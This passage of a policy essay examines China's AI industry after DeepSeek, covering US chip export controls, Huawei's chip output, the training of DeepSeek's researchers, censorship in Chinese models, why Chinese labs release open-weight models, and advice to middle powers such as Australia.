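The best evidence that Chinese chips can support a whole training run comes from another company. Meituan, which runs local delivery services, says that it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 48 billion parameters per token, and it trained on 35 trillion tokens. By the same approximation as for V3:

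6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about three times V3's total. Cunningham considers the claim feasible and consistent, although outsiders can't verify it. LongCat is competent but well below the leading models. Cunningham also estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips, compared with about five days on the same number of GB300s. The final run may be a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a new model, so a lab faces this delay many times over.

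### How many chips Huawei can make

A few successful training runs don't show how much compute China has overall. In December 2025, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wants to keep the controls, compared Huawei's output with Nvidia's. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and that its output would grow rapidly after that.

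| Year | Huawei AI chips | Nvidia AI chips | Huawei's total computing power relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | About 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | About 2% |

In McGuire's forecast, Huawei goes from making 18 per cent as many chips as Nvidia to making 40 per cent as many, but still falls further behind in computing power because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. Huawei planned for its 2026 chips, the Ascend 950 series, to have less processing power than the older 910C. But this comparison understates the new chips' value to DeepSeek. As Cunningham points out, DeepSeek trains in an 8-bit format that the 950 series supports directly and the 910C does not. McGuire's forecast also omits other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon, which shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025.

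Part of what looked like Chinese self-reliance in 2025 was foreign production that Huawei had obtained despite US export controls. Officials told CSIS that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million of the silicon dies in Huawei's AI chips and supplied them to shell companies. At that time, only about a fifth of the dies made by SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer in China, were fully functional. Huawei had also stockpiled at least a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory, because news of a planned US ban leaked months before the ban took effect.

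Restricted Nvidia chips have also kept reaching China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays the firm's estimate that the chips that have arrived use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips use about 23 megawatts. If the 1.5-gigawatt estimate is even roughly right, Chinese AI still relies heavily on American hardware.

McGuire's figures and Cunningham's are compatible. China can make enough chips for a handful of strong models, but far too few to support as many experiments, users and competing labs as American companies do. The controls have had their clearest effect on the total supply of chips.

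### US chip policy since January 2025

The US government has changed its rules on which chips China may buy several times. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, the weaker chip that the Biden-era rules had allowed. Nvidia took a charge of more than US$5 billion. In July, after its chief executive Jensen Huang met Trump, the company announced that the government would grant the licences.

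Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes this as a move from a "freeze-in-place" policy, which set a fixed limit on what China could buy, towards a "sliding scale", in which the limit rises as Huawei improves. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August the US government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD export limited numbers of chips in return for 15 per cent of their China sales. Zhang called this "constrained monetisation", meaning that the government charges for access without fully lifting the restrictions. Beijing alleged that the H20 contained back doors, which Nvidia denied, and refused to let the chips in.

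On 8 December 2025 the administration approved exports of the H200 to China in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. McGuire calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute that year than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

Far fewer chips arrived. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Beijing was partly responsible. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries came in August, and that most of each buyer's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay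 outside the mainland.

Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold US$2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter before it stopped shipping them, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). The company left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast. When it disclosed the halt in November, its chief executive did not give a reason or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

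In the same week, Washington tightened the rules on rented chips. Chinese companies had been free to rent American chips in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule, in force since 19 November. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H200s by the chip's published specifications. The cluster that trained V3 had more than two and a half times that performance.

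Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned buyers. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that Trump's officials had declined to enforce. As of December 2026, a Chinese lab can in principle receive licensed H200s, but Nvidia isn't shipping them, and the lab can no longer count on renting a large cluster abroad.

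### Does pressure weaken itself?

In her May 2026 essay, Zhang draws a general rule from this contest, which she calls "the paradox of weaponised interdependence". The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined "weaponized interdependence" in 2019 to describe a state's use of its central place in a global network to coerce others. Zhang argues that each such act gives the other side a stronger reason to end its dependence, which weakens the coercing state's leverage. US limits on chips encourage China to make its own. By the same logic, Chinese limits on rare earths, which many advanced industries need, should encourage the United States to find other suppliers.

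The reasoning depends on the target being able to act on its incentive. China has had a strong incentive to build extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, but CSIS found no Chinese maker of them. Zhang concedes that China still relies on foreign lithography equipment. Because the US and its allies restrict chip-making tools as well as chips, they make it harder for China to escape the controls as the paradox predicts.

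Coercion can also work before the target finds a substitute. China restricted rare earths in April 2025, and by July Washington had given way on the H20. Lutnick suggested that the two were connected, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said there would be no such bargain. If Lutnick was right, Beijing got its concession in about three months, much less time than it takes to open a mine and a refinery.

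China wanted independence from foreign technology before the US imposed chip controls. CSIS describes an earlier Communist Party order for government agencies and many state companies to remove foreign technology within three years. Huawei was ready to profit from the order in 2020 with an AI chip made by TSMC, but a US restriction cut off its supply. Nvidia got the business instead, so in that case American pressure set back Chinese self-reliance.

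If US pressure drives China to substitute its own chips, easing that pressure should slow the substitution. But when the US allowed sales of the H20 and H200, Beijing turned the H20 away and rationed the H200. McGuire had read the refusal of the H20 as a tactic to obtain better chips. US approval of the H200 fits that reading, but Beijing's reluctance to admit many of them does not. Rhodium Group had predicted that Chinese firms would keep supporting Huawei as insurance against the next US reversal. It added that a sliding scale of controls would also reward them for doing so, since every better Chinese chip would bring a further US concession.

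This supports a narrower version of Zhang's paradox, in which controls speed up substitution but lifting them doesn't slow it down. It also counts against the remedy Brookings proposed. In November 2026 Emily Harding of CSIS said that some US policymakers felt misled by the argument that chip sales would hold back China's own industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026). Rhodium Group thought that keeping China dependent on American chips had arguably been a workable strategy, but only before October 2022.

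## What DeepSeek shows about the AI race

Export controls limit how many chips China has, but an AI industry also needs researchers, companies willing to take risks, and customers. Sun and Zhang wrote about the researchers and risk-taking companies in January 2025. Zhang has since given more weight to the whole industry around the models than to any single model.

### Did DeepSeek's researchers train only in China?

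Sun and Zhang wrote that neither Liang nor anyone in his research team had studied overseas. They used this to argue against proposed US laws that would keep Chinese graduate students out of American universities. Supporters fear that students will take what they learn back to China, but the laws would not have stopped DeepSeek if it had managed without American training.

The claim probably comes from Liang's July 2024 interview with 36Kr, where he said the team behind V2 included nobody who had returned from overseas. He was not describing everyone who later worked on V3 and R1.

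*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions, and 49 had belonged to an American one at some point. Of those 49, 31 had spent only a year in the US. Of all the researchers, a core group of 31 worked on all five papers, including the one on V2. Half of the 28 core members with usable records had spent time abroad, so even Liang's narrower statement looks too strong, unless he was ignoring short stays.

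These figures are rough. They come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications that records jobs as well as study. It lists Liang as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although 36Kr described his background as local. It also places 15 of the authors at American institutions in 2025, including a children's hospital in Boston and the drug company Otsuka. The catalogue has probably confused some authors with other researchers of the same name. That would exaggerate the foreign ties, so the home-trained share may be higher than 55 per cent. But "none" is unlikely to be right, because all 90 records of time outside China would have to be errors or refer to work rather than study.

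People who favour restrictions could reply that the researchers with American ties matter most. Those researchers had a median of 565 citations, compared with 249 for all the authors. But part of this difference may not be real, because if the catalogue merges two people's records, it can both create a false American tie and raise the citation count.

The Hoover Institution (2026) repeated the study after V4, covering 356 authors, and found that 53.5 per cent of those with known affiliations had worked or studied only in China. About 70 per cent of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and a longer stay in the US did not predict whether they remained. The institution sees this partly as an American failure to keep the people it trains, which a ban on students would do little to fix. Sun and Zhang's policy point still holds without the word "none", because China can train most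 of a leading lab's staff itself.

### State control and censorship

Sun and Zhang also thought DeepSeek's success should teach Beijing that "excessive control kills innovation". They meant the crackdown on Alibaba and other technology companies, which the government began to relax in mid-2023. Liang founded DeepSeek that year, which fits their argument. James Wang, an investor, recalled in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) that morale was low during the crackdown and leading entrepreneurs preferred to move to America. Many of them now want to build companies in China.

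However, one success after a relaxation is weak evidence. In 2021, in the middle of the crackdown, High-Flyer bought the chips that DeepSeek started with. The state has also done more than step back. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) conclude that government support contributed substantially to the rise of Chinese open-weight models, though other factors contributed too.

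Beijing relaxed its hold on business but kept its censorship. DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and Sun and Zhang asked whether such a product could truly compete worldwide. So far, such products have competed commercially. Carl Franzen of the technology site VentureBeat told ChinaFile that businesses mostly need a model to answer questions about orders and subscriptions, and seldom about Taiwan. In August 2025, 22 of the 50 most-used generative AI apps were Chinese, and 19 of those were used mainly by people outside China. Several governments, including Australia's, have barred DeepSeek from official devices, but they cited data security.

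The bias is real. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) compared six models, and the three from DeepSeek had the highest average bias scores. R1 scored worst, largely because it gave so many stock answers.

Users can avoid some of the censorship by downloading the model, because much of the filtering happens in DeepSeek's app and website. The rest comes from training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan, cites earlier work which found that R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it. According to Lingua Sinica's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit*, researchers at the China Media Project found that even "uncensored" versions of R1 repeated the Communist Party's account of Taiwan's history. In tests for the Swedish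 Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove this kind of guidance.

Chinese companies might still lose customers if censorship makes their models worse at ordinary work. In an April 2026 letter, two House committee chairmen cited tests by the security firm CrowdStrike in which politically sensitive terms made Chinese models more likely to write insecure code. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* quotes the letter. The chairmen were arguing against Chinese models, but even a software company with no interest in Taiwan would care about that result.

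Sun and Zhang framed censorship as an obstacle to global success, but it now looks more like a consequence of that success for people outside China. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) warns that as Chinese models spread, their information controls spread with them.

### Why Chinese labs share their models

The joint article argues that DeepSeek's open methods pool expertise, which "mitigates resource constraints". Sun and Zhang don't explain how, but once a lab publishes a method that works, its rivals can skip the failed experiments that led to it. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, comparing this to a study group. The labs have no formal agreement, but each builds on what the others release.

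But a lab benefits more from other labs' openness than from its own. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, said in 2025 that releasing a model's weights does not improve the base model but can help to find customers who will build on it. A year earlier, before Kimi was open, he had said that a company with a leading model would probably be irrational to give it away. Liang gave different reasons, telling 36Kr that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that it earned the company respect and gave technical staff a sense of achievement. Sharing may well save compute for Chinese labs as a group, but these statements don't suggest that they share because compute is scarce.

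Zhang made that stronger connection in The Diplomat in August 2025, writing that Beijing was turning to open-weight software because it was "short of cutting-edge GPUs". Kotasthane and colleagues reject one common version of this idea, that labs give models away because they lack the chips to serve users themselves. Alibaba has China's largest cloud business and releases the most open models, while smaller labs with fewer chips have often tried to charge for access first. Meta, which faced no export controls, also released its Llama models openly.

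### How widely developers use Chinese models

Nobody has a complete count of how much open-weight models are used, because companies can download them and run them privately. The available measures give very different impressions. They come from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models; OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many of them; and Ramp, a financial services firm that sees what American companies pay for.

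| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, August 2024 to August 2025 (Meinhardt and colleagues) | 17.1% Chinese, 15.8% American | Whether anyone uses the downloaded model |
| New modified models on Hugging Face, September 2025 (Meinhardt and colleagues) | 63% based on Chinese models | How many people use each one |
| Traffic on OpenRouter (Kotasthane and colleagues) | Chinese open models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025 | Customers who buy directly from a lab |
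| American businesses that subscribe to DeepSeek, by Ramp's estimate (ChinaFile) | 0.1% | Downloaded copies and other companies' hosting |

The first three measures over-represent developers who choose among many models, and the last misses most of what makes open weights attractive. Together they suggest that developers now routinely build software with Chinese models, while few American companies buy anything from DeepSeek itself. Use of Chinese models has kept growing, and in October 2026 the three most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

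The most detailed account of why American companies use Chinese models comes from Congress. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and stocktaking among the uses. The chairmen found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the best in performance. They also found that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete on both price and performance.

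The chairmen regard this as a trap. They compare it to American carriers buying cheap Huawei equipment, which Congress later paid US$5 billion to remove. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Their finding that the Chinese models are good and cheap is more believable because they openly oppose Chinese technology and the finding doesn't help their case for a ban.

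### How close Chinese models are to American ones

At the end of 2026 the strongest publicly available models are American, and the strongest open-weight ones are Chinese. In April Yusuf Mahmood told the House select committee that China was generally estimated to be about seven months behind. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that K3 was much cheaper to run than the leading American models.

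The House chairmen write that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. They cite a September 2026 report from an American developer on the newest open model from Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai. The model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That is alarming, because anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. But Zhipu still trailed by about five months. Public rankings may also understate the American lead, because they leave out models that labs have withheld.

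Sun and Zhang used DeepSeek to reject the view that Chinese companies are mere imitators. The House chairmen revive that view in a new form, arguing that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. After Kimi K3 came close to an American rival in coding tests, a White House official accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of large-scale distillation. Kotasthane and colleagues cite reports that K3 has identified itself as Claude, which points to some use of Claude's outputs but doesn't show how much they contributed. Distillation also can't account for V3's design, so Chinese labs have probably both invented and borrowed.

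### From efficiency to ecosystems

In August 2025 Zhang wrote that "chips alone won't win the AI race; ecosystems will". She uses "ecosystem" to mean what surrounds the models, namely a large base of early adopters, many engineers, centrally managed data centres and export customers in developing countries. Her precedents are electric vehicles and solar panels, where she thinks scale and supply chains mattered more than any single product.

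In May 2026 Zhang contrasted the American and Chinese AI stacks, the layers an AI industry needs, from chips and data centres up to models and applications. She called the American stack "vertically integrated, proprietary and capital-intensive", with Nvidia's chips, large cloud companies and closed models. The Chinese stack relies on open models, low costs, industrial use and close alignment with state policy.

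The contrast is useful but oversimplified. Nvidia, the cloud companies and OpenAI are separate businesses, so "vertically integrated" describes Google better than the American industry as a whole. It also describes Alibaba, whose chairman says it works across the whole chain from cloud infrastructure to applications. Meta and Nvidia also offer open-weight models, and Chinese models may not stay open. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that officials have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Kotasthane and colleagues expect restrictions to begin around late 2028.

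*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional advisory commission, describes a clearer mechanism for the ecosystem claim. In one loop, open models attract users, whose improvements attract more users. In the other, as Kotasthane and colleagues summarise it, factories, warehouses and robots that use the models generate data for improving them. Limits on training chips don't directly affect this second loop. But it works only if the data gets back to the developer, and a manufacturer that runs a downloaded model on its own machines need not share any.

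Zhang's main example is Meta's attempt to buy Manus, which wrote its early code in Beijing and Wuhan before moving to Singapore. Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. In late April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, blocked the sale. By Zhang's account, officials examined the deal under rules on foreign investment, technology exports and cross-border data, and decided that some of the agent's functions, especially its ability to interpret instructions, were "key technology" that needed approval before leaving China. Zhang concluded that a move to Singapore may no longer protect a Chinese start-up, and that founders can no longer freely combine Chinese engineers with American money.

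Liang's 2024 interview suggests why the Chinese government would let DeepSeek give its models away but stop Manus from selling itself. He said that a closed model gives only temporary protection and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. A lab that releases its weights keeps its engineers, whereas Meta would have acquired Manus's engineers along with the company. The Manus case therefore fits Zhang's view that Beijing is guarding an ecosystem rather than individual products. It also reveals a weakness in that ecosystem, because Manus had wanted to leave. Blocking the sale goes against the January warning about excessive control, which Zhang does not revisit in the May essay.

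Low costs still matter in this later argument, because cheap models spread more easily, but the explanation for China's strength has changed. In January 2025 the explanation was that a small private lab had got round a shortage of chips through good engineering. In the later texts the state directs money and customers towards a national industry, and the number of users matters more than the cost of training. DeepSeek's GPU-hours aren't evidence for or against that, so the ecosystem argument mostly replaces the one about efficiency. It is also harder to test, because Zhang doesn't define what it would mean to win. The United States is ahead if winning means having the most capable model, but China may be ahead if it means supplying the models that most developers build on.

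### Advice to Australia and other middle powers

Sun and Zhang wanted research excellence, rather than geopolitics, to guide Australia's scientific ties. They warned that "growing paranoia" about Chinese partners could cause the country to miss the next breakthroughs, and urged it to invest in its own AI infrastructure and talent. The Hoover figures partly support them, because China clearly has researchers worth working with. But excellence alone can't settle cases where a first-rate project also has military uses, and the article offers no rule for those.

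In August 2025, Zhang proposed a "portable safety floor" for middle powers such as Britain, France and South Korea, which are strong in research but can't build the whole AI stack. The floor is a minimum set of checks that governments would require when they buy AI systems. It would include independent attempts to make a system misbehave, reports of incidents and a log of updates, and trusted laboratories in different countries would recognise the results. These checks would work well for a service that one company runs, but they are harder to apply to open weights, because anyone can modify a downloaded model, rename it and pass it on without keeping a log. Zhang's list also has no test for political bias, although she and Sun had raised censorship seven months earlier.

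Her second proposal was a "compute commons", a shared public cloud for universities, small firms and public-interest projects. Open-weight models make this more practical, since users could adapt a strong model without paying to train one. The commons would still need chips, and the best ones currently come from Nvidia, so it would reduce its members' dependence on any one country's models more than their dependence on American hardware. Zhang also suggested faster visas for people who test AI safety, and audited data-sharing in health, climate and disaster response.

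By May 2026 she was more worried about the consequences of a split. Companies might have to meet two sets of technical standards, and Australia might have to work within both stacks. Kotasthane and colleagues recommend that India deliberately do something similar, using both American and Chinese systems without depending on either, and building domestic strength in a few areas such as applications and industrial data.
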